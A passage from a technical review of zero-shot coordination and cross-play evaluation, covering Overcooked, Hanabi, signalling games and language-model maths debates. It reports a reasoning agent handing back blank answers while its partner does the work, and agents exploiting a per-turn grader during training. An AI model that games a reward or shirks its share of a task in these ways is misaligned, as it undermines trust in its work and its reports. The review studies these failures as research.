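In Forced Coordination, a counter divides the kitchen. One cook can reach only the onions and plates, and the other can reach only the pots and the serving point. For every soup, the first cook has to pass three onions and a plate across the counter, and the second has to cook and serve. If either cook stopped working, the pair would score zero. All ten agents scored about 199 in self-play, or about ten soups per episode, so neither cook can have been idle.

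Yet some cross-play pairs deliver less than one soup per episode on average. These agents could not free-ride in training, and each network had learned both jobs. They also had no need for a code, because both cooks could see the whole kitchen. A small difference in habits may be enough to cause this failure. For example, one cook might leave onions on a part of the counter where the other has never had to collect them.

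If every cross-play pair either matched the self-play score or scored zero, 31% of pairs would have to score zero for the average to be 138. Free-riding in the two-action game makes a similar share of cells dark, 25%. So neither a patchy matrix nor the share of dark cells proves that agents free-ride. Qu and colleagues may still be right about free-riding in their gridworld, where one cook can do the whole job.

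*Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (Mahlau, Schubert and Rosenhahn, 2024) points out that rewards in Forced Coordination depend heavily on the other agent's actions. This dependence rules out free-riding, but it also means that if one cook freezes in an unfamiliar situation, the other can't deliver anything.

### Starting from other agents' situations

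To test whether unfamiliar situations cause the failures, Gessler and colleagues changed how training episodes begin. They call the method state augmentation, and it works like this:

1. All ten agents play with one another and with themselves.
2. The experimenters save every tenth state from these games in a shared pool. A state includes where the cooks are, what they are carrying and what is on the counters and in the pots.
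3. Each agent trains in self-play as usual, except that every episode starts from a random state in the pool.
4. The experimenters then empty the pool and refill it with games between the updated agents. They repeat the cycle ten times, with the same total number of training steps as for the ordinary agents.

Each agent therefore practises in situations that strangers helped to create, but only ever plays with a copy of itself.

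| Layout | Self-play after augmentation | Cross-play after augmentation | Share of score lost in cross-play, before | Share lost, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 269 | 198 | 55% | 26% |
| Forced Coordination | 200 | 193 | 31% | 4% |
| Counter Circuit | 184 | 140 | 64% | 24% |

None of the pairings fails completely any more. Gessler and colleagues infer that the ordinary agents failed because they reached states they had never encountered with their own partner. The clearest evidence comes from Forced Coordination, where the loss in cross-play almost disappears while the self-play score stays the same.

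With augmentation, agents in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit still lose about a quarter of their score with a new partner, so the paper's claim that augmentation nearly closes the gap in every layout is too strong. Some of the loss in Coordination Ring may come from uneven skill, since a few of the augmented agents found a faster strategy worth about 300 points and others didn't.

The test partners are also not entirely held out, because the shared pool contains states they produced. And because all ten agents start from the same states, they might converge on the same strategy without ever playing together. Gessler and colleagues argue that training only in self-play prevents shared conventions, but they tested augmented agents only with each other. Pairing augmented agents with the ordinary ones, which never used the pool, would show whether they can handle an unfamiliar partner's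 habits.

### Kitchens where the cooks have to communicate

Gessler and colleagues concluded that the standard layouts mostly test how many situations an agent has practised. They built OvercookedV2 to test coordination itself. In their experiments, each cook could see only two cells in every direction and started in a random position. A display showed which of two recipes to cook, but only one cook could see it. Serving the wrong dish lost the pair 20 points.

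The new layouts come in three kinds, each with a simple and a harder version:

- In Grounded Coordination, the informed cook can press a button that shows the recipe to its partner, but this costs points. A private code is free, so self-play favours the code.
- In Test-Time Protocol Formation, there is no button. The cooks find out when a delivery was correct, so they could in principle work out a code during the game.
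- In Demo Cook, there is neither a button nor feedback, but the informed cook can put the first ingredient in the pot and let its partner infer the recipe.

Ordinary self-play agents had a gap of roughly 140 to 220 points in these layouts. The table gives the results for the simple versions.

| Layout | Ordinary self-play | Ordinary cross-play | Augmented self-play | Augmented cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
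| Grounded Coordination | 154 | −55 | 156 | −17 |
| Test-Time Protocol Formation | 145 | −81 | 161 | −55 |
| Demo Cook | 172 | 36 | 170 | 112 |

Two cooks that stand still score 0, so a negative average means many pairs keep working and serve the wrong dish. Recordings of the games showed that agents had invented signals that didn't work with a new partner, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter.

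State augmentation helped most in the simple Demo Cook layout, where any cook can infer something about the recipe from an ingredient in the pot. It helped much less in the other two layouts, because an agent can't learn what a stranger's signal means by practising with a copy of itself. The harder Demo Cook layout doesn't fit this explanation well, since cross-play rose only from 40 to 60 there.

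Other methods didn't close the gap either. Other-Play, which here shuffled the names of the ingredients, raised cross-play in the simple Grounded Coordination layout to 4. Fictitious co-play trains an agent with a population of self-play agents, including earlier versions of them. It reached 46 in cross-play, but scored only 64 in self-play.

### One partner, many kitchens

If agents fail with new partners because they have practised in too few situations, varying the kitchen should help, even if their training partner never changes. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* by training agents in self-play on a huge range of generated kitchens.

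Their generator takes the walls of one of the five standard layouts, removes everything else, and places new equipment and cooks at random. It makes sure the task is still possible, sometimes rotates the kitchen, and rejects any kitchen whose equipment is arranged as in a standard layout. It can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ kitchens. Each agent trained for 3 billion steps.

In cross-play on the five standard layouts, these agents averaged about 131 points. They had not seen these kitchens in training, although they had seen the same walls. They still beat agents trained on those layouts, both with IPPO and with two methods that vary the partner instead of the kitchen.

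Jha and colleagues also mapped where agents went in Counter Circuit. IPPO agents tended to follow a fixed route and rarely visited other parts of the kitchen, while agents trained on many kitchens spread out more evenly and spent the most time near the equipment. In one IPPO run, the cooks circled clockwise and the top cook did more of the work. In another, they circled anticlockwise and the bottom cook did more. Agents from these two runs struggled to work together, but an agent trained on many kitchens could work with either.

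This supports the unfamiliar-situation explanation, but the two runs differed in both direction and effort. A tester could separate these causes by comparing the two ways of pairing agents across the runs. The directions clash equally in both, but one pairs the two harder-working cooks and the other pairs the two that do less. If effort is the problem, the second pairing should do much worse.

Varying the kitchen can also prevent conventions from forming. Jha and colleagues show this with a game in which two agents score only while they stand on different goal cells. If the cells are always in the same places, a pair can settle on a rule such as "red goes up, blue goes down", which may clash with another pair's rule. If the starting positions and goals keep changing, each agent has to watch where its partner is going. Agents trained this way were paired with partners from other runs in a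 layout they had never seen, and scored 0.931 on a normalised scale where perfect play would score 0.955. The success of varied training in Overcooked could therefore come from more practice in unusual situations, fewer arbitrary habits, or both.

More variety doesn't always help. When Jha and colleagues also made the training partner act at random half the time, cross-play on the standard layouts fell from 131 to 28. They suspect that the extra noise slowed learning, so a larger network or longer training might have helped.

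### Partners that take detours

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, keep the kitchen the same and make the partner take unusual routes. They train two policies together:

1. They pick one or more states from earlier games and treat them as blocked. A helper policy knows which states these are and loses points for getting close to them, so it learns to do the task by another route.
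2. The main policy trains with the normal reward and doesn't know what is blocked. Its partner is sometimes a copy of itself and sometimes the helper.
3. As training goes on, they less often block states that are essential to the task, such as picking up a plate, because a helper that can't do its job is a poor partner to learn from.

They test only the main policy. The next table compares its cross-play scores with those of plain IPPO, their rerun of the many-kitchens method, and a version of state blocking without the helper.

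| Layout | IPPO | Many kitchens | State blocking without helper | State blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 187 | 219 | 165 | 256 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 499 | 251 | 226 | 493 |
| Coordination Ring | 41 | 175 | 98 | 316 |
| Forced Coordination | 10 | 81 | 105 | 160 |
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 52 | 38 | 168 |

State blocking greatly improves cross-play in every kitchen except Asymmetric Advantages, where IPPO already had almost no gap. Kang and colleagues found that blocking mostly changed helpers' routes between the same pots and ingredients, and that these covered the variety they saw across self-play runs. This is what you would expect if unfamiliar routes were confusing the agents.

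The method is less useful than state augmentation for finding the cause, because the helper changes both the situations and the partner's behaviour. The version without the helper also keeps two features from an earlier method: the partner sometimes makes random moves, and the agent tries to predict its partner's next action. In Forced Coordination, that version achieves 95 of the 150 points that full state blocking gains over IPPO. Random moves also create unfamiliar situations, so this result fits the explanation, but predicting the partner's actions might help for other reasons.

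The scores probably overstate somewhat how well state blocking works, because Kang and colleagues chose its settings separately for each kitchen, using experiments that measured cross-play. They list only five base layouts for their rerun of the many-kitchens method, so it is unclear whether the test kitchens were new to those agents.

The IPPO scores also differ a lot between the two papers. In Forced Coordination, both groups' agents scored about 200 in self-play, but cross-play was 138 for Gessler and colleagues and 10 for Kang and colleagues. Kang and colleagues trained for three times as many steps, used a network with memory and weighted the entropy bonus a quarter as much. The smaller bonus may be part of the reason, because larger ones improved cross-play in Hanabi, and agents that act more randomly in training encounter more situations. This 128-point difference is more than twice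 the 55 points that state augmentation added in the same kitchen.

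## Language models paired with unfamiliar models

The agents described so far were networks that learned a single game from scratch. Qu and colleagues also tried SRPO on language models that solve maths problems together. SRPO trains each agent against an adversary whose behaviour stays close to that of the agent's partner.

### A debate over maths problems

The problems come from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Each debate has three rounds. In the first, each model receives only the problem and writes out its reasoning and an answer. In the second and third, it also receives what both models wrote in the previous round and can revise its answer.

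Qu and colleagues trained four Qwen models, with 0.5, 0.6, 3 and 4 billion parameters, using IPPO and SRPO. They then paired models of different sizes trained with the same method. They scored each pair by joint accuracy, which counts a problem as solved only if both models give the right final answer.

| Pair | IPPO | SRPO | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B and 0.6B | 0.605 | 0.622 | 2.8% |
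| 0.5B and 3B | 0.651 | 0.686 | 5.4% |
| 0.5B and 4B | 0.846 | 0.873 | 3.2% |
| 0.6B and 3B | 0.573 | 0.616 | 7.5% |
| 0.6B and 4B | 0.711 | 0.848 | 19.3% |
| 3B and 4B | 0.709 | 0.732 | 3.2% |

SRPO scores higher in all six pairings, but the gain of 19.3% is an outlier. Without it, the average gain falls from 6.9% to 4.4%. The six results also aren't independent. Each model appears in three pairs, so one SRPO model that happened to turn out well would raise three of the scores.

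Qu and colleagues don't report error bars or the number of training runs for this experiment. If they used all 1,319 problems in GSM8K's usual test set, the difference between two accuracies has a standard error of up to about 1.9 percentage points. The smallest gain, 1.7 points, could easily be chance. The largest, 13.7 points, is far too big to come from the choice of problems, though it could still come from variation between training runs.

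In a second test, each trained model debated with Llama 3.2-1B, a small model made by another company and not trained to debate. This time the score is the trained model's own accuracy.

| Trained model | IPPO | SRPO | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.378 | 0.405 | 7.1% |
| 0.6B | 0.587 | 0.671 | 14.3% |
| 3B | 0.552 | 0.632 | 14.5% |
| 4B | 0.901 | 0.917 | 1.8% |

This is better evidence that SRPO helps with unfamiliar partners, because two of the four models gained about 8 points each.

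### Copying is not always free-riding

The 0.5B model relies heavily on its partner. After IPPO training, it got 38% of problems right when paired with Llama. When it was paired with the 4B model, both models were right on 85% of problems, so its own accuracy was at least 85%. It must have adopted many of the 4B model's answers. The SRPO-trained version did the same, getting 41% right with Llama and at least 87% with the 4B model.

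In this debate, copying a stronger partner is a good strategy because the pair scores only if both are right. With IPPO, the 0.5B model was a better partner for the 4B model than the 0.6B or 3B model, even though it did worst alongside Llama. The 0.6B model may have kept its own wrong answers or led the 4B model to abandon right ones. If SRPO corrected either behavior, that would explain the outlier. Counting how often each model switched from a wrong answer to a right one, and the reverse, would test this.

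A free-riding model would not try to solve the problem in the first round because it could copy its partner's answer in the second. If both models did this, neither would have a good answer to copy. Free-riding should therefore lower accuracy before the debate, which Qu and colleagues tracked during training as a measure of reasoning ability. They found no difference in this accuracy between IPPO and SRPO, and concluded that SRPO changes only how well the models collaborate. The same result suggests that the IPPO models were not free-riding, or at least no more than the SRPO models were.

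The evidence for better collaboration is less direct. Qu and colleagues measure it by accuracy after the debate, which was slightly lower for SRPO during training. They attribute this to SRPO models debating with an adversary at the time. SRPO's advantage appears only with the new partners, and the results for those pairs don't include accuracy before the debate. SRPO may also have made the models better at checking a written solution, a kind of reasoning that first-round accuracy doesn't measure.

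The theorem about free-riding doesn't apply here. It limits the difference in private costs, and the paper describes no private costs for the debate. It also requires an entropy bonus, which Qu and colleagues set to zero. The results couldn't have shown a checkerboard either, because they don't identify a worker and a free-rider in each run. They also leave out the scores of pairs that trained together, so readers can't calculate the gap between self-play and cross-play.

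### A model that hands back blank answers

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* provides direct evidence that one language model can leave the work to another. It examines ReMA, a system in which two agents take turns working on a maths problem. A planner breaks the problem into steps, and a reasoning agent is supposed to carry them out. Both agents are the same network with different instructions, and every turn gets the same reward, which depends only on the final answer.

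In one example, the problem is to count the arrangements of the letters in "ELLIPSE". The planner does the whole calculation itself but overlooks the second E, and gets 2,520 instead of 1,260. The reasoning agent returns a blank. The planner then declares the problem finished, and the reasoning agent repeats the wrong answer.

The researchers measured each agent's contribution by its effect on what came next:

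1. They took one turn and blocked the network's attention to every word in it.
2. They compared the network's predictions for the next turn with and without the block, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
3. They treated a small difference as a sign of laziness, because the conversation would have continued in much the same way without that turn.

Before training, both agents had substantial influence. After ReMA training, the reasoning agent had much less influence than the planner. In a 7B model, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly at first and then fell almost to zero.

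An agent may have little influence because it makes little effort, or because it carefully checks a correct plan and agrees with it. The blank replies make low effort the more likely explanation here.

How much the laziness hurt accuracy is less clear. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, accuracy fell from 75.0% before training to 74.4% after it, a difference of three problems. In a more informative comparison over seven sets of problems, the trained pair averaged 52.0%, while a single 7B model trained alone averaged 55.1%.

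The paper attributes the laziness to the training formula, which divides the weight of each turn by the number of turns in the conversation. Each turn in a correct two-turn conversation therefore gets three times as much weight as a turn in a correct six-turn one. Blank replies keep conversations short, and lazy conversations were shorter during the first 20 training steps. But the same division should also discourage wrong short conversations more strongly than wrong long ones. The paper states the opposite, which doesn't follow from its formula. Whether the division favours laziness therefore depends on how often short conversations succeed.

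One remedy was to instruct the planner not to calculate the answer and the reasoning agent never to give a blank reply. This narrowed the difference in influence but raised accuracy on MATH500 only to 75.6%. Another remedy, using a separate model to grade every turn, made training collapse after about 30 steps, probably because the agents learned to exploit the grader.

The researchers' method removes the division by the number of turns, adds a reward for turns that influence the next one, and lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again. (The printed formula for influence has the wrong sign, presumably by mistake, and would reward turns that made no difference.) With these changes, the 7B pair averaged 58.4% and beat the single model. With 14B models, the new method averaged 62.5%, compared with 58.1% for the single model and 57.2% for ReMA.

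All three changes seem to matter. On a set of olympiad problems, the full method scored 52.3% with the 7B model. The score fell to 45.3% without the reward for influence, 47.9% with the division put back, and 50.6% without restarts. These scores measure accuracy, so they don't show how much each change reduced laziness. Both agents' influence grew during training, but the method rewards influence directly, so this is weak evidence that they did more useful work.

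This laziness arose without a private penalty for effort, as it did with the lazy agents in mazes. The experiment did not pair agents with unfamiliar partners. If the reasoning agent idles in every run, a planner from one run and a reasoning agent from another might do no worse than a pair that trained together, because the planner does the work in both pairs.

### One defector among cooperators

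In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) paired each of four language models with each of the others in both seats, giving 12 ordered pairings. The models were Llama-3 8B and 70B and Qwen2.5 32B and 72B, none of which they trained for the task. Each pair played four games with two actions each, under three kinds of prompt. The prompts asked the models to answer in one word, to reason step by step first, or to reason privately first. Each of the 144 combinations of pairing, game and prompt ran ten times, for 50 rounds per run, and the models could see the results of earlier rounds.

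One of the games was the prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 3 points each, and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player therefore earns more by defecting, whatever the other player does.

When the models gave one-word answers, the three larger models cooperated in every round with copies of themselves and with one another. The 8B model almost always defected against its own copy. In all six pairings that included the 8B model, both players defected in nearly every round.

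Lekeas and Stamatopoulos report each pair's distance from a Nash equilibrium. In this game the distance is 0 if both players always defect and 2 if both always cooperate, so a small distance is bad for the pair. The next table converts the distances to average points per player per round, rounded to whole numbers.

| | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
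| Llama 70B | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen 32B | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen 72B | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Every cell in the 8B model's row and column is dark, and all the other cells are bright. The diagonal cells average 2.5 and the off-diagonal cells average 2, but this gap disappears without the 8B model. In a checkerboard, by contrast, a free-rider does badly with other free-riders but well with workers.

The difference comes from the payoffs. In the two-action game that produces the checkerboard, a worker facing an idle partner should keep working, because one worker is enough to earn the reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator facing a defector gets nothing and does better by defecting too. The larger models made this switch after seeing how their partner played. The 8B model's problem is also visible before any cross-play, because the model scores poorly with its own copy, whereas a worker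 and a free-rider that trained together score well.

The players' interests conflict in this game, so a dark cell doesn't mean they failed to understand each other. The 8B model was also following its instructions to maximise its own payoff. In the stag hunt, where the same outcome is best for both players, all 12 pairings, including those with the 8B model, stayed close to an equilibrium worth at least 3 of the possible 4 points.

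Average scores are even less informative for the other two games. In matching pennies, one player wins what the other loses, so every pair averages 0, but in some pairings of larger models the player in the first seat finished up to 64 points ahead. In Battle of the Sexes, the players want to choose the same action but disagree about which one. Eleven of the 12 pairings mostly settled on the first player's favourite, whichever model was in that seat. That action was also listed first in the prompt, which could be why the models chose it.

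The pattern in the prisoner's dilemma also depends on the prompt. Two copies of the 70B model almost always defected when they reasoned step by step first, so its diagonal cell would also be dark. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also tested each model with its own copy under different wordings. When they described the game as a neutral task but kept the words "Cooperate" and "Defect", the 8B model cooperated about half the time. When they also renamed the actions "Circle" and "Square", the larger models' cooperation dropped from nearly 100% to between 36% and 52%. They didn't repeat the cross-play with these wordings, so the matrix describes four models under one prompt.

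### Two meanings for one light

Language models can also fail together when their interests are identical. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* with the pet game, in which Alice can use a light to signal "cat" or "dog" to Bob for free, or give up points to show him the pet. Showing it takes away 5 points here instead of 3, which leaves a certain 5 of the 10 points for a correct guess. A wrong guess loses 10 points, so signalling is better only if Bob will guess right more than 75% of the time.

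The prompt explained cross-play and told the models to aim for a high score in it, but most pairings of different models still averaged well below 5. Gemini 3 Pro consistently switched the light on for a cat, which worked when its partner was a copy of itself. In one recorded game, GPT-5.2 played Bob and took the light to mean a dog. Gemini wrote in its reasoning that neither meaning was better, but signaled anyway. This is the same kind of failure as in Hanabi, and it wasn't free-riding, because neither model had any work to avoid.

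More capable models didn't reliably do better. Hayler and colleagues gave each model the same situation 100 times. Several large models turned the light on regardless of which pet they saw, so the signal carried no information. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, nearly always showed Bob the pet. Among newer models, more reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 show the pet more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol showed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

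Telling GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy didn't help either. It then showed the pet in about 5% of cases instead of 75%. In the other cases, it switched the light on for both animals, so even a copy could not have learned anything from the signal.

Hayler and colleagues got better results by giving every model the same short text about general principles of coordination. The models then consistently chose to show the pet and earned the guaranteed 5 points. The text doesn't mention a particular game, but it works only if the developers of both models have agreed to use it.

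## Partners from other seeds, implementations and algorithms

A shared text about coordination helps two language models only if both developers adopt it. Research on zero-shot coordination usually makes a similar assumption, that all teams agree on a training algorithm and then each team writes its own code and trains its own agents. A full test would need several teams, but most researchers run one implementation with several seeds and hope that the cross-play score also holds for other people's code.

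### The same algorithm in different code

Wolski and colleagues tested that hope with Other-Play, which shuffles interchangeable labels during training. They used the game Yokai, in which players secretly look at face-down cards and try to group them by colour. They call the test cross-implementation cross-play.

1. They trained Other-Play on top of IPPO with three kinds of network and two weights for the entropy bonus. The two kinds of network with memory did much better in self-play than the kind without.
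2. They created variants by changing details on which two teams could easily differ, such as the learning-rate schedule, the initial weights, the number of layers and the discount on later rewards. This gave 22 implementations with 8 seeds each, or 176 policies.
3. They discarded 11 implementations whose average self-play score was below 5.
4. They paired the policies from the other 11 implementations, both within and across implementations.

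Cross-play scores averaged 4.89 within implementations (95% confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17) and 4.85 across them (4.75 to 4.94). Wolski and colleagues conclude that testing across seeds is a reasonable substitute for testing across implementations. The difference of 0.04 is uncertain by roughly 0.3 points either way, so different code might still lower the score by up to about 7%.

Both figures are cross-play scores, so their similarity doesn't show that either is good. For example, if every implementation produced one worker and one free-rider, cross-play would be equally poor within and across implementations, so comparing the two scores wouldn't reveal the free-riding.

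Discarding weak implementations makes sense, because a team whose agents can't play with each other would notice and fix the code. But a self-play threshold doesn't catch every implementation detail that harms cross-play. When Forkel and colleagues changed how much IPPO relies on its own predictions in Hanabi, cross-play collapsed, but the self-play score only fell from 24.47 to 24.43. Wolski and colleagues varied the same parameter in Yokai. Their agents may have been less sensitive to it because, unlike Forkel and colleagues' agents, they trained with Other-Play.

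Forkel and colleagues also paired Hanabi agents trained with different entropy weights. The agents were almost perfectly compatible when both weights were high and close together. Two teams that follow the same description but choose different weights could therefore produce incompatible agents.

Wolski and colleagues point out that they tested only one game, one base method and one algorithm for zero-shot coordination. Their variants also came from a single group, which changed the details of IPPO but not how Other-Play shuffles labels. Independent teams might disagree about which labels are interchangeable, or settle on different policies that tie for the best Other-Play score.

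### Different algorithms

In *Any-Play*, Lucas and Allen (2022) dropped the assumption that partners use the same algorithm. They call ordinary cross-play "intra-algorithm" and propose "inter-algorithm" cross-play, an agent's average score with agents from every other algorithm in a pool. Their pool contained 128 Hanabi agents from nine algorithms. They paired every agent with every other, and with itself, for 2,500 games per pairing, about 41 million games in total.

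Lucas and Allen also calculated a one-sided score, which pairs agents built for unfamiliar partners only with agents that were not. The second group came from independent Q-learning (IQL), value decomposition (VDN) and the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD). In the table, AUX is the extra task of predicting one's own cards, OP is Other-Play, OBL is Off-Belief Learning and AP is Any-Play, their own method.

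| Algorithm | Self-play | Same algorithm | Other algorithms | One-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 23.8 | 11.9 | 11.1 | – |
| VDN | 23.8 | 8.1 | 9.2 | – |
| SAD | 23.9 | 4.5 | 7.3 | – |
| SAD + AUX | 24.1 | 17.7 | 13.1 | 5.9 |
| SAD + OP | 23.9 | 15.3 | 12.2 | 5.8 |
| SAD + AUX + OP | 24.1 | 22.1 | 13.1 | 5.6 |
| OBL | 24.2 | 24.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| SAD + AP | 21.6 | 13.5 | 10.3 | 6.4 |
| SAD + AUX + AP | 22.5 | 20.4 | 14.2 | 7.4 |

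OBL shows most clearly why testing with other seeds is not enough. Its agents lose nothing when paired across seeds, but they score only 5.2 with agents from other algorithms. Lucas and Allen suggest that separate OBL runs converge on the same policy, which agents from other algorithms are unlikely to share. Partners from other algorithms are not always harder to play with, though, since SAD agents do better with them than with other SAD agents.

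Across the nine algorithms, the correlation between the same-algorithm and other-algorithm scores is only 0.24, but OBL alone accounts for this low figure. Without OBL, the correlation is 0.95, so cross-play between seeds ranked the other eight algorithms very well. Six of those eight build on SAD, as do 98 of the 128 agents, so most agents had closely related partners in the pool. Cross-play between seeds may therefore be a poor guide to how an agent will do with unrelated algorithms, even if it predicts how the agent will do with related ones.

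The one-sided scores are less encouraging. Among the five algorithms other than OBL, they have almost no correlation with same-algorithm cross-play (0.07). The best score by any algorithm was only 7.4 out of 25. These results are from 2022, and methods have improved since, but newer agents would need to take the same test to show that they do better with unrelated partners.

### Any-Play and a checkerboard of conventions

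Any-Play is meant to prepare an agent for many styles of play. One player, the specializer, receives a random number at the start of each game. Its partner, the accommodator, doesn't see the number and has to guess it from how the specializer plays. Both earn a bonus for good guesses, so the specializer learns a recognisably different style for each number, while the accommodator learns to work with all of them. In Hanabi, Lucas and Allen test only the accommodator. With partners trained by other algorithms, it scored about a point higher than the next-best methods, but it lost about a point and a half in self-play.

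They also trained ten agents on the pet game, with a 5-point penalty for showing the animal. With only one possible number, Any-Play is the same as ordinary self-play, and the cross-play matrix is a checkerboard even though no agent is free-riding. The bright cells are pairs that happen to give the signals the same meaning, and the dark cells are pairs that give them opposite meanings.

When Any-Play used four numbers, every pair scored 5, the best that strangers can reliably do. The first player has four actions and used all of them to reveal its number, so its signals carried no information about the pet, and the second player learned to rely only on what it saw for itself. With two, three, five or six numbers, some of the checkerboard remained. Any-Play's success here therefore depended on the number setting happening to match the first player's four actions.

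### Should partners have agreed on an algorithm?

Wolski and colleagues adopt the formal definition of zero-shot coordination, in which developers agree only on an algorithm. Lucas and Allen object that real teammates may not have agreed on one.

The case for assuming agreement is that the problem may have no good answer without it. If half of an agent's possible partners think a light means "cat" and the other half think it means "dog", no fixed signal works with all of them. Good play then depends on which partners are in the pool. Lucas and Allen accept that scores from different pools aren't comparable, and that a pool full of agents designed to play with strangers would favour others of the same kind. Their one-sided score removes that advantage, but it still depends on which agents the tester collects. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025)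 uses the same score with a different pool, made up of 40 agents from four self-play methods.

Competing firms would find it hard to agree on a training algorithm, and an agent will also meet products that predate any agreement. Developers who can agree on an algorithm could perhaps agree on a convention directly, which would be simpler. The usual reply is that they can choose an algorithm once, before they know which games their agents will face, but would need a new convention for each game.

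The right test partners depend on where the agent will work. A firm whose robots meet only each other can test them across seeds and software versions, but an agent sold to work with anyone's software needs to be tested with partners from other algorithms. Fukushima and colleagues warn that even scores with those partners may measure compatibility with other AIs rather than with people.

### Ninety cells from ten runs

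A large cross-play matrix can make a score look more certain than it is, whatever kind of partners it includes. Cells in the same row or column share an agent, so one weak agent lowers all of them.

Suppose a method produces a good agent 90% of the time and a weak one 10% of the time. Two good agents score 20 together, and any pair with a weak agent scores 2. The average over all possible pairs is 0.81 × 20 + 0.19 × 2 = 16.6. A tester who trains ten agents will get one of these results:

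| Weak agents among the ten | Probability | Average cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 20.0 |
| 1 | 39% | 16.4 |
| 2 | 19% | 13.2 |
| 3 or more | 7% | 10.4 or less |

If one of the ten agents is weak, its row and column contain 18 of the 90 off-diagonal cells, and the average of 16.4 is close to the truth. The usual standard error is the standard deviation of the cells, 7.2, divided by the square root of 90, or 0.76. But if the tester repeated the whole experiment many times, the averages would have a standard deviation of 3.1, about four times as large. The usual formula assumes that the 90 cells are independent, but they all come from the same ten agents.

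Forkel and colleagues propose using each run in only one pairing, so that ten runs make five independent pairs. In the example, four pairs score 20 and one scores 2. The average is still 16.4, but its standard error is now 3.6, which is close to the true uncertainty. The extra cells add little in this example, since the average of five pairs varies between experiments by 3.2, hardly more than the average of all 90 cells.

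Getting an accurate standard error this way can take a lot of computing time. Teams of four need four new runs for every independent score, and one run of four-player Hanabi took Forkel and colleagues more than 80 hours. They therefore used the usual formula for their own Hanabi results. Their two reported scores for two-player Hanabi at an entropy weight of 0.01 differ by about 7 points, with standard errors of only 1.89 and 0.79. Such a large difference would be very unlikely if those errors were accurate, so they are plausibly underestimates.

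A remedy that takes less compute is to keep the full matrix, leave out one run at a time and see how much the average changes. In the example, leaving out the weak agent raises the average to 20, and leaving out any one of the good agents lowers it to 16. The standard formula for this method, called the jackknife, also gives an error of 3.6.

Pairing each seed once does not change the expected share of pairings that include a weak seed, though Wolski and colleagues give concern about weak seeds as a second reason for doing it. Three of the eight seeds in one of their implementations were noticeably weak, and they say these seeds would take part in a disproportionate number of pairings in the usual scheme. At least one of the three is in 18 of the 28 possible pairs, or 64%, which is also the expected share when the eight seeds are paired at random, each once. As Forkel and colleagues note,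 the usual average is unbiased and only its standard error is wrong.

Neither method helps if the tester never sees a weak agent. In the example, this happens 35% of the time, and every cell is then 20, so both methods give an error of zero. Wolski and colleagues found that scores in Yokai clustered around several values, so they trained eight seeds per implementation. With eight runs, the chance of missing a type of agent that appears 10% of the time is still 43%. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes 29 runs.

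Playing more games doesn't solve this problem either. Lucas and Allen played so many that their standard errors are all 0.02 or less. But OBL's scores come from only five trained agents, so we can infer almost nothing from these errors about how a sixth agent would score.

### What an average hides about free-riding

A weak agent is fairly easy to spot because its whole row is dark and its self-play score is usually low too. A free-rider, however, passes a self-play check. In the two-action game, the free-riding runs average 0.55 in cross-play, and another method could get the same average with every pair scoring exactly 0.55. But the free-riding runs get nothing done in a quarter of their pairings, which could matter far more than the average if a failure is dangerous or expensive.

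Qu and colleagues report the standard deviation alongside the mean. It would separate these two methods, but distinguishing free-riding from a few weak agents requires the individual cells.

Even the standard score for a pair of runs can hide the failure, because it averages over seats. Suppose the free-rider is in seat 2 in run A and in seat 1 in run B. Mixing the runs one way pairs the two workers, who score 0.6, and mixing them the other way pairs the two free-riders, who score 0. The average is 0.3, which looks like mediocre teamwork in both pairings, although one did adequately and the other failed completely. The published matrix should therefore keep the two seat orders separate.

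Reporting each agent's average and worst scores would also help. With agents from other runs, a worker averages 0.7 and scores 0.6 in its worst pairing, while a free-rider averages 0.4 and scores 0 in its worst. The lowest cell in a large matrix may be low by chance, so the tester should replay the worst pairings with new games before reporting their scores. An average over the worst tenth of cells is also less sensitive to chance than the lowest cell.

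### Finding groups of compatible agents

With dozens of agents, it is hard to find a structure by eye, especially if the agents are in an arbitrary order. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, sort runs into groups automatically. They first calculate a similarity score for each pair of runs:

s(A, B) = [ J(A in seat 1, B in seat 2) + J(B in seat 1, A in seat 2) ] / [ J(A with A) + J(B with B) ]

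The similarity is the sum of the two cross-play scores divided by the sum of the two self-play scores. It is 1 if swapping partners loses nothing and 0 if the mixed pairs score nothing. In the invented three-run matrix near the start, where runs A, B and C had self-play scores of 20, 18 and 22, the similarity is 26/42 = 0.62 for A and C, 12/38 = 0.32 for A and B, and 10/40 = 0.25 for B and C, so A and C are more similar to each other than either is to B.

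To find groups among more runs, Ni and colleagues use self-tuning spectral clustering. It treats the similarities as link strengths in a network and calculates the network's main eigenvectors, which give each run a set of coordinates. If the runs fell into k completely separate groups, some rotation of the first k eigenvectors would leave each run with a single nonzero coordinate identifying its group. For each possible k, the method looks for the rotation that comes closest to this, then picks the k with the best fit.

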